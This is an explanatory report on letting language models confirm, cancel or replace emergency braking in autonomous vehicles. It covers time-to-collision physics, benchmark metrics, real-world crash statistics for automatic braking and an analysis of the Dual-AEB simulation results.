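# Letting a Language Model Control Emergency Braking in an Autonomous Vehicle: Benefits and Risks

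## What does an emergency brake decide, and what would a language model take over?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes without waiting for a driver or driving software to act. In an ordinary car, it backs up a driver who reacts late or not at all, while in an autonomous vehicle it backs up the software that chooses the path and speed. The US federal rule *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) requires AEB on light vehicles built from September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers.

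An emergency braking system decides only whether to brake hard now, and it does so many times a second. Conventional systems use fixed rules, usually a threshold on the time left before impact. Since 2024, researchers have tried giving part of the braking decision to a language model, the kind of AI that powers chatbots. In *Dual-AEB*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) presented what they believe to be the first such system. They cite studies in which conventional systems cut rear-end collisions by 25 to 50%, but they proposed using a language model because those systems do not understand the scene ahead.

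### One braking event

*Autonomous Emergency Braking with Sensor Fusion*, a worked example from the engineering-software company MathWorks, simulates a car with a camera and a radar driving along a street. A child crosses from the right, behind other vehicles that block both sensors. If nothing intervenes, the car hits the child when the child is halfway across its front.

The sensors first detect the child 2.3 seconds into the run. Mihalascu explains in *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?* that cameras help identify what an object is, while radar measures how far away it is and how fast the gap is closing. A tracking algorithm merges the detections from both and continuously estimates each object's position and velocity. Decision logic then picks out the "most important object", the one ahead in the car's own lane, and passes on its distance and relative speed.

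The controller then calculates the risk by comparing the time left before impact with the time the car would need to stop under light, medium and full braking. As the time left falls below each of these in turn, the controller moves up a stage. A warning to the driver sounds immediately after the first detection. The first partial braking begins at 2.4 seconds, only a tenth of a second after that detection, and the car comes to a stop at 4.1 seconds, about 2.1 metres short of the child.

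The emergency brake's final output is a request to the vehicle's ordinary service brakes. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) defines emergency braking as a "braking demand" to those brakes and sets its minimum at 5.0 m/s² of deceleration. It also lets the system abort the demand once the danger has passed, for instance because the car in front has pulled away.

In an autonomous vehicle, perception software turns sensor readings into a list of objects, planning software chooses a trajectory, and control software converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)*, from the open-source driving software Autoware, describes an emergency brake that runs alongside these modules, ten times a second by default. The brake can use the path that the control module predicts and the objects that perception has found. It can also work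 without them by extrapolating the vehicle's path from measured speed and turning rate, then searching the raw distance measurements for anything in the way. If faulty position data causes the control module to predict the wrong path, the path extrapolated from sensor data may still lead to the obstacle, in which case the brake stops the vehicle.

The sensor-based check is deliberately crude and does not distinguish a child from a cardboard box. By default, it counts any cluster of at least ten points as an obstacle if at least one of them is more than 10 centimetres above the ground.

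### The last moment to brake

Most of these decisions rely on time-to-collision (TTC), the gap to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. A car 30 metres behind another and gaining on it at 10 metres per second has a TTC of 3 seconds. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions*, a test protocol of the European crash-rating programme, states the underlying assumption that both parties keep their present speed. That assumption can mislead. When one car follows five metres behind another and both are doing 100 km/h, the gap isn't closing, so there is no finite TTC until the front car brakes.

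How small can the TTC get before braking comes too late? Take a stationary obstacle, a car travelling at speed *v*, and brakes that deliver a constant deceleration *a*. The car needs *v/a* seconds to stop. Its speed falls evenly from *v* to zero, so it averages *v*/2 on the way and covers

*v*/2 × *v/a* = *v*²/(2*a*).

The last moment to brake comes when the gap equals that distance. Dividing by the closing speed, which is *v*, gives the TTC at that moment:

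TTC = *v*/(2*a*).

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop, which corresponds to a time to collision (TTC) of 0.87 seconds. The stop takes twice as long, 1.74 seconds, because TTC is calculated at constant full speed and a braking car averages half of that. Doubling the speed doubles the critical TTC and quadruples the stopping distance.

Emergency braking controllers are designed to act before the last possible moment. MathWorks' controller compares TTC with the whole stopping time *v/a*, so it acts at twice the minimum stopping distance for a stationary obstacle. Autoware's formula adds the distance the vehicle covers before its brakes respond, plus a fixed margin. With the default settings (one second of response time, a gentle 3 m/s² of assumed braking and two metres of margin), the threshold for stopping from 50 km/h is about 48 metres. In practice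 the module would act later, because by default it checks only 1.5 seconds of the path ahead, or roughly 21 metres at that speed. Each additional second spent reaching a decision would bring the vehicle nearly 14 metres closer to the obstacle.

Rearranging the formula gives the *required deceleration*, the constant braking that would just avoid contact. It equals the closing speed squared, divided by twice the gap. At 50 km/h, it is 4.8 m/s² at a gap of 20 metres, 8 m/s² at 12 metres, and 9.6 m/s² at 10 metres. If the tyres can deliver only 8 m/s², a car 10 metres away will still hit the obstacle, but at about 21 km/h instead of 50. This is why official definitions of AEB include mitigating a collision as well as avoiding one.

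The brake can fail in two ways. A *false activation*, or phantom braking, is emergency braking when no collision threatened. A *missed activation* is a failure to brake when emergency braking was needed. The US standard limits false activations by requiring that, on a test track, the system add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to any braking by the driver. The test objects include a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, which a car can safely drive over.

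Adjusting the settings mostly trades missed obstacles for unnecessary stops, or the reverse. According to Autoware's documentation, a longer detection distance and harder braking would prevent more collisions but may also cause more unnecessary stops. Its height filter has a similar tradeoff, because a rule that discards low clusters as noise will also discard a real object lying on the road. Reducing both errors together requires better information about the vehicle's surroundings, which a language model would be meant to provide.

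### What language models take in and put out

A language model is a large neural network that has learned from enormous quantities of text to continue a given text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A vision-language model also takes images. An encoder cuts each image into patches and converts them into the same kind of internal representation the network uses for words, so the model can answer written questions about a picture. In a vehicle, "language model" nearly always means a vision-language model.

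In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) show a model five frames of driving video and restrict its reply to a few tokens, in effect "Anomaly" or "Normal". Zhang and colleagues bring their model closer to controlling the brake. It writes out its reasoning with a special marker in the text, and a small added network converts the model's internal state at that marker into a braking signal between 0 and 1.

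A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces driving actions directly. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) summarizes the design as *a* = *H*(*F*(*x*)), where *x* stands for inputs such as camera images, laser scans, a language instruction and the vehicle's own state. *F* is a vision-language model, and *H* is an "action head" that turns the model's internal state into an action *a*. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds of head. Some generate an action token by token, like text, which adds delay; others compute all the numbers in a single pass. *ExploreVLA* (2026), a typical driving example, takes recent front-camera frames, a plain-language command and the vehicle's status, and outputs a series of future positions for the vehicle. A VLA brakes by placing these positions closer together, rather than by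 making a separate braking decision.

The hope is that such models will recognise situations that a rule cannot. Zhang and colleagues give two examples. The brake lights of a neighbouring car might indicate a pedestrian in a blind spot, and a conventional detector may mistake a face on a truck's advertisement for a person and trigger the brakes. However, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls vision-language models too slow for real-time control and weak in spatial awareness on their own. The company's head of onboard software also told Axios that even the best models still hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* says token-by-token reasoning can make response times long and hard to predict. *MoRAL* (2026) warns that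 a model that wrongly reports an emergency could get the vehicle hit from behind.

### Five grades of authority

How much any of this matters depends on what the model's output can do to the brake. Existing designs fall into five grades.

**The model advises.** Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes beside it may be physically clear, so a purely geometric system could drive past. The vision-language model signals the vehicle to reroute or turn around. Faster components still control the driving, and a separate onboard layer checks each trajectory they produce. Plus (2025), a developer of self-driving trucks, describes a model that similarly suggests slowing down or shifting lanes.

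**The model may add braking.** Runwal and colleagues run their model once or twice a second, alongside the main control loop. When it reports an anomaly with high confidence, it hands the vehicle over to a fail-safe system, which can carry out a *minimal-risk manoeuvre*, the stop or pull-over that an automated vehicle performs when it can no longer drive safely. The model has no other control over the vehicle. Runwal and colleagues say that, at its present accuracy, the model must not be the only safety layer.

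**The model may cancel braking**, which means stopping or withholding a braking command that the conventional brake has issued. In Dual-AEB, a rule-based module projects the positions of the vehicle and its neighbours three seconds ahead in steps of 0.2 seconds, and decides to brake if the time to collision (TTC) drops below a threshold or the projected outlines collide. The module can brake directly, or it can describe its decision in words (for example, a collision with the black vehicle on the left in 1.2 seconds) to the language model, which confirms or changes it. Half of the training examples contained a wrong initial decision, so that the model would not learn to always agree. UN Regulation 152 already gives a comparable power to drivers, who must be able to interrupt emergency braking with an action that shows they are aware of the emergency, such as flooring the accelerator.

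**The model replaces the conventional brake.** Zhang and colleagues also tested this arrangement by removing the rule-based module and leaving the emergency decision to the language model alone. A VLA that drives without a separate emergency brake would also make that decision alone.

**The model can choose another action instead of an emergency stop.** *SACA* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets a language model choose among eight policies: full braking; a sharp lane change left or right, with or without braking; a controlled skid that leaves the car sideways to the road, facing left or right; and no intervention. In its leading example, a truck comes from the left, running a yellow light that is about to turn red, while pedestrians cross ahead of the car. The model picks the skid so that the truck hits the rear of the car instead of the cabin and the pedestrians are not hit.

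Cancelling, replacing and substituting are all forms of *override*, in which the model's decision takes the place of the conventional one. They differ in kind from advising and adding. Suppose the conventional brake and the model each output yes or no to braking. If the model only advises, the conventional output stands. If the model can add braking, the car brakes when *either* output is yes. The car then fails to brake in an emergency only if both systems miss it, so the model cannot cause a missed activation that the conventional brake would have avoided. The model can still cause false activations, which are dangerous in traffic.

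If the model has the power to cancel, the car brakes only when both the conventional brake and the model detect an emergency. Compared with the conventional brake alone, false activations cannot increase and missed activations cannot decrease, because the model can only cancel activations, not add them. Under replacement, the model makes the decision instead of the conventional brake, so both kinds of error depend on the model. Under substitution, the model also chooses the manoeuvre, so it can correctly predict a collision and still choose a manoeuvre that ends worse than a straight stop.

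A language model might mistake the child in the MathWorks simulation for a picture on the side of a van. If the model can only advise or add braking, the car still stops 2.1 metres short of the child. If it can cancel braking, the same mistake releases the brakes with the child still in the road.

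## How is emergency braking judged, and how well does the conventional system do?

The simplest measure of an emergency brake is its *collision rate*, which is the share of test runs that end in contact or, on public roads, the number of crashes per distance driven. If the car still hits something, the *impact speed* shows how much the brake helped. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car that hits an obstacle at 21 km/h instead of 50 km/h carries less than a fifth of the energy into the crash.

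Testers also count false activations, per hour or per distance driven, because a system that often brakes needlessly could still have an excellent collision rate on a test track with no car following. The acceptable rate of false activations is very low per decision. A system that checks the road ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If one in a million were wrong and each error triggered the brakes, the car would brake unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving.

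Collisions are also rare. A few hundred simulated runs may contain only a handful, which makes it hard to tell a good braking system from a slightly better one by counting crashes. Researchers therefore count near misses as well, mostly using TTC.

### Near misses in seconds

*Minimum TTC* is the lowest value TTC reaches during a run. *Time below a threshold* is the total time TTC spends under a limit, such as 3 seconds, so it distinguishes a brief close approach from a long period of driving too close.

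*Enhanced TTC* drops the assumption that both parties keep their present speed. Take a gap *g*, a closing speed *u*, and a closing speed that grows at a rate *a*. Contact comes at the time *t* when

*ut* + ½*at*² = *g*,

which gives

*t* = (√(*u*² + 2*ag*) − *u*)/*a*.

For the two cars travelling at 100 km/h five metres apart, *u* is 0. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car does nothing, *a* is 8 and the enhanced TTC is 1.1 seconds. If the rear car brakes harder, *a* is negative and the quantity under the root can fall below zero, which means the cars never touch. However, the formula needs an estimate of acceleration, which is usually noisier than distance or speed.

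### What TTC hides

The same TTC can be much more dangerous at a higher speed. For a stationary obstacle, the deceleration needed to stop in time equals the speed divided by twice the TTC. At a TTC of one second, a car doing 10 m/s (36 km/h) needs 5 m/s², which any car in good condition can achieve. A car doing 30 m/s (108 km/h) needs 15 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres allow.

TTC also makes a very slow car look safer than it is. A car 20 metres from an obstacle has a TTC of 1.3 seconds at 15 m/s and 10 seconds at 2 m/s. A stopped car has no finite TTC, even if it has stopped in a live motorway lane. A system can therefore improve its average TTC just by driving slowly.

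The usual TTC also covers only what is ahead of the car. Suppose a car at 20 m/s is 30 metres behind a lorry doing 10 m/s, so its TTC is 3 seconds. A van follows 15 metres behind the car, also at 20 m/s, and its driver takes one second to react.

If the car slows at a gentle 2 m/s², it matches the lorry's speed after five seconds, with 5 metres to spare. Its TTC falls to a minimum of 2.2 seconds and is below a 3-second threshold for four seconds. The van's driver brakes equally gently, but one second late, and also ends up with 5 metres to spare.

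If the car brakes at 8 m/s² instead, it matches the lorry's speed in 1.25 seconds, with almost 24 metres of the gap remaining. TTC never drops below its initial 3 seconds, and the time below the threshold is zero. Both measures have improved, but the van's driver, still one second late, now brakes at 4 m/s² and would need just over 16 metres of room. The van has only 15, so it hits the car at a speed difference of about 11 km/h.

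Measuring TTC from the van to the car would have revealed the problem. A claim that a system "improves TTC" therefore means little without knowing how fast the car drove, how hard it braked and whether the test included a vehicle behind it.

### Language-model drivers that stayed slow

Slow driving can produce a good safety score in practice, too. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) put two small language models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, in sole control of a car in a highway simulator. At each step the model received, as text, the car's speed and the TTC in the left, current and right lanes. It replied with one of five actions: speed up, slow down, change lane left, change lane right, or "idle" (carry on as before). The prompt told the model to treat a TTC below 2 seconds as dangerous, to move to a clearly safer lane when its own was blocked, and to aim for about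 30 m/s when safe.

The comparison driver is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a reward for speed and a penalty for crashing. Each driver completed 100 runs in each of three settings. The table gives the share of runs without a collision, followed by a speed score, which is 0 for an average of 20 m/s or less and 1 for 30 m/s or more.

| Setting | Reinforcement learning | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B |
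|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 89% / 0.68 | 87% / 0.23 | 91% / 0.07 |
| Highway, lighter simulation | 79% / 0.64 | 72% / 0.26 | 94% / 0.05 |
| Merging | 73% / 0.74 | 31% / 0.56 | 75% / 0.14 |

Gemma has the best collision result in every row. But its highest, 94%, came at a speed score of 0.05, or about 20.5 m/s, which is close to the bottom of the scale. It never changed lanes. Qwen drove fastest when merging and crashed in more than two-thirds of those runs.

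Anvar and colleagues also tested both models on single situations. In one, the TTC was 1 second in the car's own lane and the left lane, and 4 seconds in the right lane. A person would most likely move right, as the prompt advised, but both models slowed down. In another, the car was travelling at 25 m/s with a TTC of 6 seconds ahead, and both models idled although the car had room to speed up.

In the simulator, faster traffic pulls away from a slow car and leaves fewer vehicles for it to hit. Anvar and colleagues warn that this may inflate the apparent benefit of caution. On a real motorway, the faster traffic would be coming up from behind. The reinforcement-learning agent showed the same trade-off between safety and speed as the language models. With more training, it went from 63% to 89% collision-free on the highway, while its speed score fell from 0.83 to 0.68.

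These models were small and received no camera images, so the result is only weak evidence of how a large vision-language model would drive. It is stronger evidence that a collision rate should be reported with a measure of progress.

### The TTC term in the NAVSIM score

NAVSIM, a benchmark that Dauner and colleagues introduced in 2024, does put progress beside safety, and developers of VLAs often report results on it. It takes a recorded moment of real driving, asks the system for a trajectory covering the next four seconds, and plays that trajectory out while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score for each scene is

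NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C)/12.

NC stands for "no at-fault collision" and DAC for staying within the drivable area. Both are multipliers, so an at-fault crash with another road user makes the whole score zero. EP measures progress along the route, and C measures comfort.

Each scene either passes or fails the TTC term. At each step along the trajectory, the scoring program projects the car's motion forward at constant speed and heading. If the projected car would hit something within about one second, the term is 0 for the scene; otherwise it is 1. A published TTC result of 95 therefore means that 95% of scenes passed. A system with 95 came very close to a collision less often than a system with 90, but did not necessarily keep a larger gap. The one-second limit is close to the last moment when a car travelling at 50 km/h can brake to avoid a collision (0.87 seconds).

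A car that stayed parked in its lane would score 7/12, or about 58 out of 100, if it got no marks for progress and full marks for everything else. Progress carries the same weight as TTC, so a car can't get the best score by standing still. The original version of NAVSIM does less to discourage needless hard braking. The cars behind replay their recorded movements whatever the scored car does, and if one of them hits it from behind, the collision term does not count it as the scored car's fault. The van in the example above would therefore not lower the car's score in that version.

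On NAVSIM, recorded human driving scores 100 on the TTC term and about 95 overall. Of two VLAs from 2025, AutoVLA scored about 98 on TTC and 89 overall, and DriveVLA-W0 scored about 95 and 90. TransFuser, an older driving network without a language model, scored about 93 and 84. The VLAs clearly improved on it, but NAVSIM tests ordinary planning over four seconds, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a system handles emergencies.

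### Crash reductions on the road

Millions of police crash reports provide much stronger evidence for conventional emergency braking. The largest analysis comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles of model years 2015 to 2023 with police reports from 16 states.

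Cars with AEB may be driven more or less than cars without it, and police reports do not record mileage. PARTS accounts for this with quasi-induced exposure, a method that compares crashes AEB should prevent with control crashes it should not affect. If cars without AEB run into the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 control crashes, and cars with AEB do so 51 times, the estimated reduction is 49%.

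PARTS found that vehicles with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 49.1% less often. The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries. Across crashes of all severities, it grew from 44% to 53% with newer generations of the technology. MITRE, which runs PARTS, quotes the partnership's co-chair, Schuyler St. Lawrence, as putting the reduction in rear-end injury crashes at nearly 60% for vehicles of model years 2021 to 2023. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found that pickups with AEB had a 43% lower rear-end crash rate, according to F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*.

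The benefit is far smaller for pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists. PARTS measured an 8.5% reduction in single-vehicle frontal injury crashes involving them. The estimated reduction for fatal or serious injuries was 10.0%, but there were too few cases for it to be statistically significant.

The 49% may not fully carry over to an autonomous vehicle. Every vehicle with AEB in the study also had a forward collision warning, so the figure reflects the combined effect of the warning, the brake and the human driver. Driving software needs no warning and does not get distracted, so it should already avoid many of the crashes that AEB prevents for people, leaving fewer but harder cases for the emergency brake. However, PARTS knew only whether a vehicle left the factory with AEB, and some drivers may have switched it off, which would make the brake look less effective than it is. The estimate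 also covers only crashes in which the equipped car struck the one ahead, so it leaves out any in which AEB braked unnecessarily and the car was hit from behind.

Many of the cars counted in these numbers have fairly basic systems. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) describes a 2016 commitment by 20 carmakers to fit AEB to nearly all their US light vehicles. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph (16 km/h) in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Many current models do much better, and since 2024 IIHS has tested at higher speeds, with a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets as well as a car. The federal standard is even more demanding, though NHTSA now wants to move the deadline for meeting it from 2029 to 2031.

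### Track tests by speed

Track tests show the speeds at which automatic emergency braking fails to prevent a collision. For *Progression of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2024), the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested three mid-sized SUVs, each in a 2017 or 2018 version and a 2024 version. Drivers headed straight at a stationary dummy car without braking. AAA tested a vehicle at 45 mph only if it had avoided the target at 35 mph, and at 55 mph only if it had avoided it at 45 mph.

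| Speed | 2017–18 models: collisions avoided | 2024 models: collisions avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 12 mph (19 km/h) | 11 of 15 runs | 15 of 15 |
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 7 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 5 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| 45 mph (72 km/h) | 5 of 5 (Subaru only) | 10 of 15 |
| 55 mph (89 km/h) | 0 of 5 (Subaru only) | 0 of 7 |

The improvement up to 35 mph is large, and earlier braking does not always explain it. At 35 mph, the 2017 Jeep Grand Cherokee began braking at an average TTC of 1.12 seconds and hit the target every time, at about 24 mph. The 2024 model began braking at an average of 1.15 seconds and stopped every time, with about 7 feet (2.1 metres) to spare. Since the two started braking at nearly the same TTC, the 2024 model must have braked harder. A test that recorded only the TTC at activation would have missed this difference.

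The 2024 Nissan Rogue shows the weakness of braking at a fixed TTC. It started braking at a TTC of about 1.8 seconds at both 35 and 45 mph. But a faster car needs to start braking at a higher TTC, and the average gap between the stopped Rogue and the target shrank from 5.3 feet at 35 mph to 1.5 feet at 45 mph. In two of the 45 mph runs, the Rogue stopped about two inches from the target.

At 55 mph, every car failed. In two runs, the Rogue neither warned the driver nor braked, and the driver had to swerve. The 2024 Subaru Outback braked in all five of its runs but still hit the target each time, at speeds from 8 to 29 mph. In its best run, it started braking at a TTC of 2.6 seconds, when a steady deceleration of 4.8 m/s² would have been enough to stop, but it braked too gently for too long. In its worst run, it started at 1.2 seconds and would have needed about 10 m/s², more than an ordinary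 car's brakes and tyres can reliably provide.

The percentages come from three vehicle models, with five runs at most speeds and one kind of target on a dry, straight track, so they can't be generalized to the whole market. Even so, the pattern shows that a language model could only worsen how these 2024 vehicles brake for the rear of a stationary car near 35 mph.

### Where conventional braking fails

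The conventional system is weak at high speed and in the dark. In a 2022 study for IIHS, Jessica Cicchino found that cars with pedestrian braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, a more favourable estimate than that of PARTS. But she found no difference in the dark on roads without street lighting, or when the car was turning.

Many emergency braking systems fail in crossing traffic because the other vehicle enters the car's path from the side, often at the last moment. In 2022 AAA tested vehicles in two common types of junction crash, one with a car crossing at a right angle and one with a left turn across the path of an oncoming car. Emergency braking prevented none of the collisions.

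Detectors also have trouble with objects that look unfamiliar. In tests that IIHS published in January 2025, two of three cars often hit a pedestrian dummy at night when it wore reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing. The strips, which help human drivers see a person, apparently made the dummy harder for the cars to detect.

NHTSA has also investigated false activations for years. Each investigation starts with a preliminary evaluation, which the agency can upgrade to an engineering analysis. It must do so before it can demand a recall. The table shows the main cases. The reports are unconfirmed allegations from owners and manufacturers.

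| Vehicles | Number | Reports | Reports of a crash | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V and Accord | about 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | Engineering analysis, April 2024; software update for some, July 2026 |
| Volkswagen Atlas | 101,066 | 187 | 1 | Engineering analysis |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | Engineering analysis, January 2025 |
| Freightliner and Western Star trucks | about 250,000 | 347 | 24 | Engineering analysis, October 2025 |
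| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | about 25,900 | 0 | Closed, June 2026 |

For the large Honda case, the vehicle and complaint totals come from the trade publication Carrier Management (2024), while NHTSA reports the 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents. The Volkswagen figures come from NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, and the Insight and Passport figures come from NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025).

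In the four cases that concern AEB, there is roughly one report for every 500 to 1,000 vehicles. This is not a rate of false activations, because many owners never complain, some complain about braking that was justified, and nobody knows how far the vehicles had driven. Honda told NHTSA that some customers possibly had an inadequate understanding of the system. Many owners alleged that dealers could not reproduce the fault or called it normal. In July 2026, *Product Update* (Blank, 2026), a message from Honda's manager of recalls to its US dealers, attributed unexpected deceleration in certain vehicles to "software programming issues" and announced an update. The update covers Accords from 2018 to 2020 and CR-Vs from 2017 to 2019, whereas the investigation runs to model year 2022 for both.

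About 7% of the truck reports in NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) involve a crash, compared with less than 2% in each of the car cases, and one truck report involves a death. The manufacturer, Daimler, replied that the vast majority of false activations are very brief and slow the truck by about 5 mph. NHTSA also found that a different supplier's AEB, fitted to the same truck models, had drawn significantly fewer complaints. Better conventional engineering can evidently reduce false activations, so a fair trial of a language model should compare it with the best conventional braking system available.

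Tesla's "phantom braking" is the best-known case of unnecessary braking, but NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports that the fault was distinct from AEB and occurred only while cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was engaged. Cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds on fast, clear roads, often in sunshine with shadows on the surface. The data partly matched Tesla's 2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. NHTSA identified no collisions, and complaints fell to three in the first half of 2026. It closed the investigation because the demonstrated hazard was low, but did not rule out a defect.

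Drivers usually dealt with a false activation by pressing the accelerator. A driverless car has nobody to do that, so it will complete the false braking unless another part of the system recognises the error. This is the best argument for scene understanding. A model that can distinguish a shadow from a barrier, or a worker in reflective clothing from a traffic sign, would address errors that no change to the TTC threshold can fix. It might also help at junctions by detecting that a driver is about to turn.

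A language model helps less with the other failures. If it uses the same camera, its images of an unlit road are just as dark. It also cannot shorten the stopping distance at 55 mph, and if it takes time to respond, the car travels farther before stopping.

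## What happens to collisions when a language model confirms or cancels the brake?

Zhang and colleagues released Dual-AEB in October 2024 to help emergency braking systems identify false alarms and detect hazards they would otherwise miss. In simulation, adding their language model to a rule-based brake reduced collisions by a further 7 to 10%. This result supports using a model as a second opinion on braking, but it is much weaker evidence for letting the model cancel a brake, because the gain probably came from extra braking.

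### From bounding boxes to a brake signal

Dual-AEB relies on separate driving software for the car's planned path, the area where it can drive and a box around each road user. The rule-based module uses these for its three-second projection and triggers a decision to brake if even one step has a low TTC or an overlap between boxes.

If the module refers its decision to the language model, the model also receives a sequence of images from the front camera. It then works through three sets of questions. First, it describes the surroundings, including the weather, visibility, grip and road type. Second, it lists the critical objects, with their positions, distances and what they are likely to do next (in one example, a black vehicle 14.26 metres away has its left indicator on and is probably about to turn). Finally, it considers the rule-based decision and classifies the situation as normal,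 early warning or emergency braking.

The text itself does not operate the brake. The braking signal comes from the model's internal state at the special marker in the text, a long list of numbers *h*. The small added network computes a weighted sum of these numbers and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

*s* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where *x* = *w*·*h* + *b*.

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A signal *s* near 1 calls for emergency braking.

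During training, the model is penalized separately for errors in its text and in the signal. If a scene requires braking, the signal penalty is −log *s*, which is 0.11 for a signal of 0.9 and 2.30 for a signal of 0.1. If the scene is safe, the penalty is −log(1 − *s*). A false activation therefore receives the same penalty as an equally confident missed one, although the two can have very different consequences on the road.

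The text and the signal can disagree in this arrangement, a weakness that may be common in driving models. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into real driving scenes, directly in the vehicle's path. Two of the VLAs they tested, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, mentioned the pedestrians in their written reasoning but mostly failed to act on them. A model's sensible explanation is therefore poor evidence that its braking decision was sensible.

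### Why half the prompts were wrong

Zhang and colleagues trained the model on about 120,000 samples from MM-AU, a collection of real dashcam accidents, and 133,000 from Bench2Drive, a set of simulated driving scenarios. They held back a tenth for testing. The researchers used GPT-4 to generate question and answer templates, then filled in the known facts about each scene.

Half of the initial decisions in the training data were wrong, so the model could not score well just by repeating them.

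If those errors fell evenly on emergencies and safe scenes, the prompt would recommend braking in half of each. The recommendation would then carry no information about which kind of scene it was, and the model would have to use the images to tell.

A model trained on braking advice that is right only half the time may overrule the brake too readily. A working rule-based brake is right far more often than that, and it uses measured distances and speeds that a camera model can only estimate. Training on the brake's actual error rate would teach the model how much to rely on it, but would also give the model few examples of errors to correct.

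### Collisions in simulation

For the closed-loop test, Zhang and colleagues attached Dual-AEB to two existing driving networks, VAD and UniAD, neither of which contains a language model. The cars drove Bench2Drive scenarios in the CARLA simulator. The language model was small, with half a billion parameters in its text component, and the system called it every 2.5 seconds. The rule-based module could brake on its own between calls.

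The table gives the collision rate, followed by Bench2Drive's driving score, which combines several measures of driving performance. The researchers define the collision rate as the average number of collisions per scenario, but values this high make sense only as collisions per 100 scenarios.

| Emergency brake | VAD: collisions / score | UniAD: collisions / score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.19 / 39.42 | 87.06 / 37.72 |
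| Rules only | 56.43 / 43.22 | 74.53 / 38.47 |
| Language model only | 53.42 / 44.75 | 71.68 / 39.46 |
| Both | 50.86 / 45.23 | 69.02 / 40.32 |

The full system removed 19.3 collisions per 100 scenarios with VAD and 18.0 with UniAD. The rules alone removed 13.8 and 12.5 respectively, about 70% of the improvement in both cases. Adding the language model removed roughly another 5.5 collisions per 100 scenarios.

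This split depends on which component comes first. The model alone achieves about 86% of the total improvement, and adding the rules to it removes only 2.6 or 2.7 more collisions. The two overlap because both detect many of the obvious hazards. The 5.5 points are still the more useful figure, because cars already have conventional brakes and the practical choice is whether to add a model.

Chance alone might explain a difference of that size. Bench2Drive's standard test has 220 routes, so 5.5 fewer collisions per 100 routes would mean about 12 fewer in total, or 112 instead of 124 with VAD. If collisions were independent random events, two runs of an identical system would differ by at least 12 collisions more than 40% of the time. Using the same routes for both runs should reduce this noise. The effect is probably real, because the four arrangements rank in the same order for both driving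 networks, but the researchers report no repeated runs or margins of error.

The success rate, the share of scenarios the car completes successfully, barely changed. It stayed at 10.00% with VAD and rose from 9.54% to 10.00% with UniAD, a gain of one scenario out of 220. (The results table misprints this gain as 0.06.) Zhang and colleagues explain that the brake does not change the car's planned path, so it cannot steer the car around an obstacle. Also, when the number of collisions in a scenario falls from two to one, the collision rate improves but the scenario still counts as a failure.

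These networks were poor drivers, with a success rate of 10%. DriveAdapter, another network in the same comparison, completed 30.71% of scenarios without Dual-AEB, even though its driving score of 42.91 was lower than the 45.23 of VAD with Dual-AEB. DriveAdapter had the advantage of learning from an expert driver's internal features. An emergency brake has more crashes to prevent when the driving software makes so many mistakes than it would with a competent driver.

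### What the model contributed

The extra fall in collisions probably came mostly from the model braking when the rules did not, or before they did. Cancelling a brake can prevent a collision only if the braking itself would have caused one, for instance because the car behind could not stop in time. In every other case, cancelling leaves the number of collisions unchanged or increases it. The model-only result supports this explanation, since the model had no rule-based decision to cancel and there were still fewer collisions than under the rules.

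If so, letting the model add braking but not cancel it might have kept most of the benefit. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

The rule-based brake was also at a disadvantage because it relied on VAD or UniAD to detect objects. If the network missed a pedestrian, neither the planned path nor the brake would account for that person. The language model processed the camera images directly. Some of its advantage may come from this second check of the road, which an ordinary object detector could also provide. A closed-loop run with such a detector in place of the language model would have shown whether it does.

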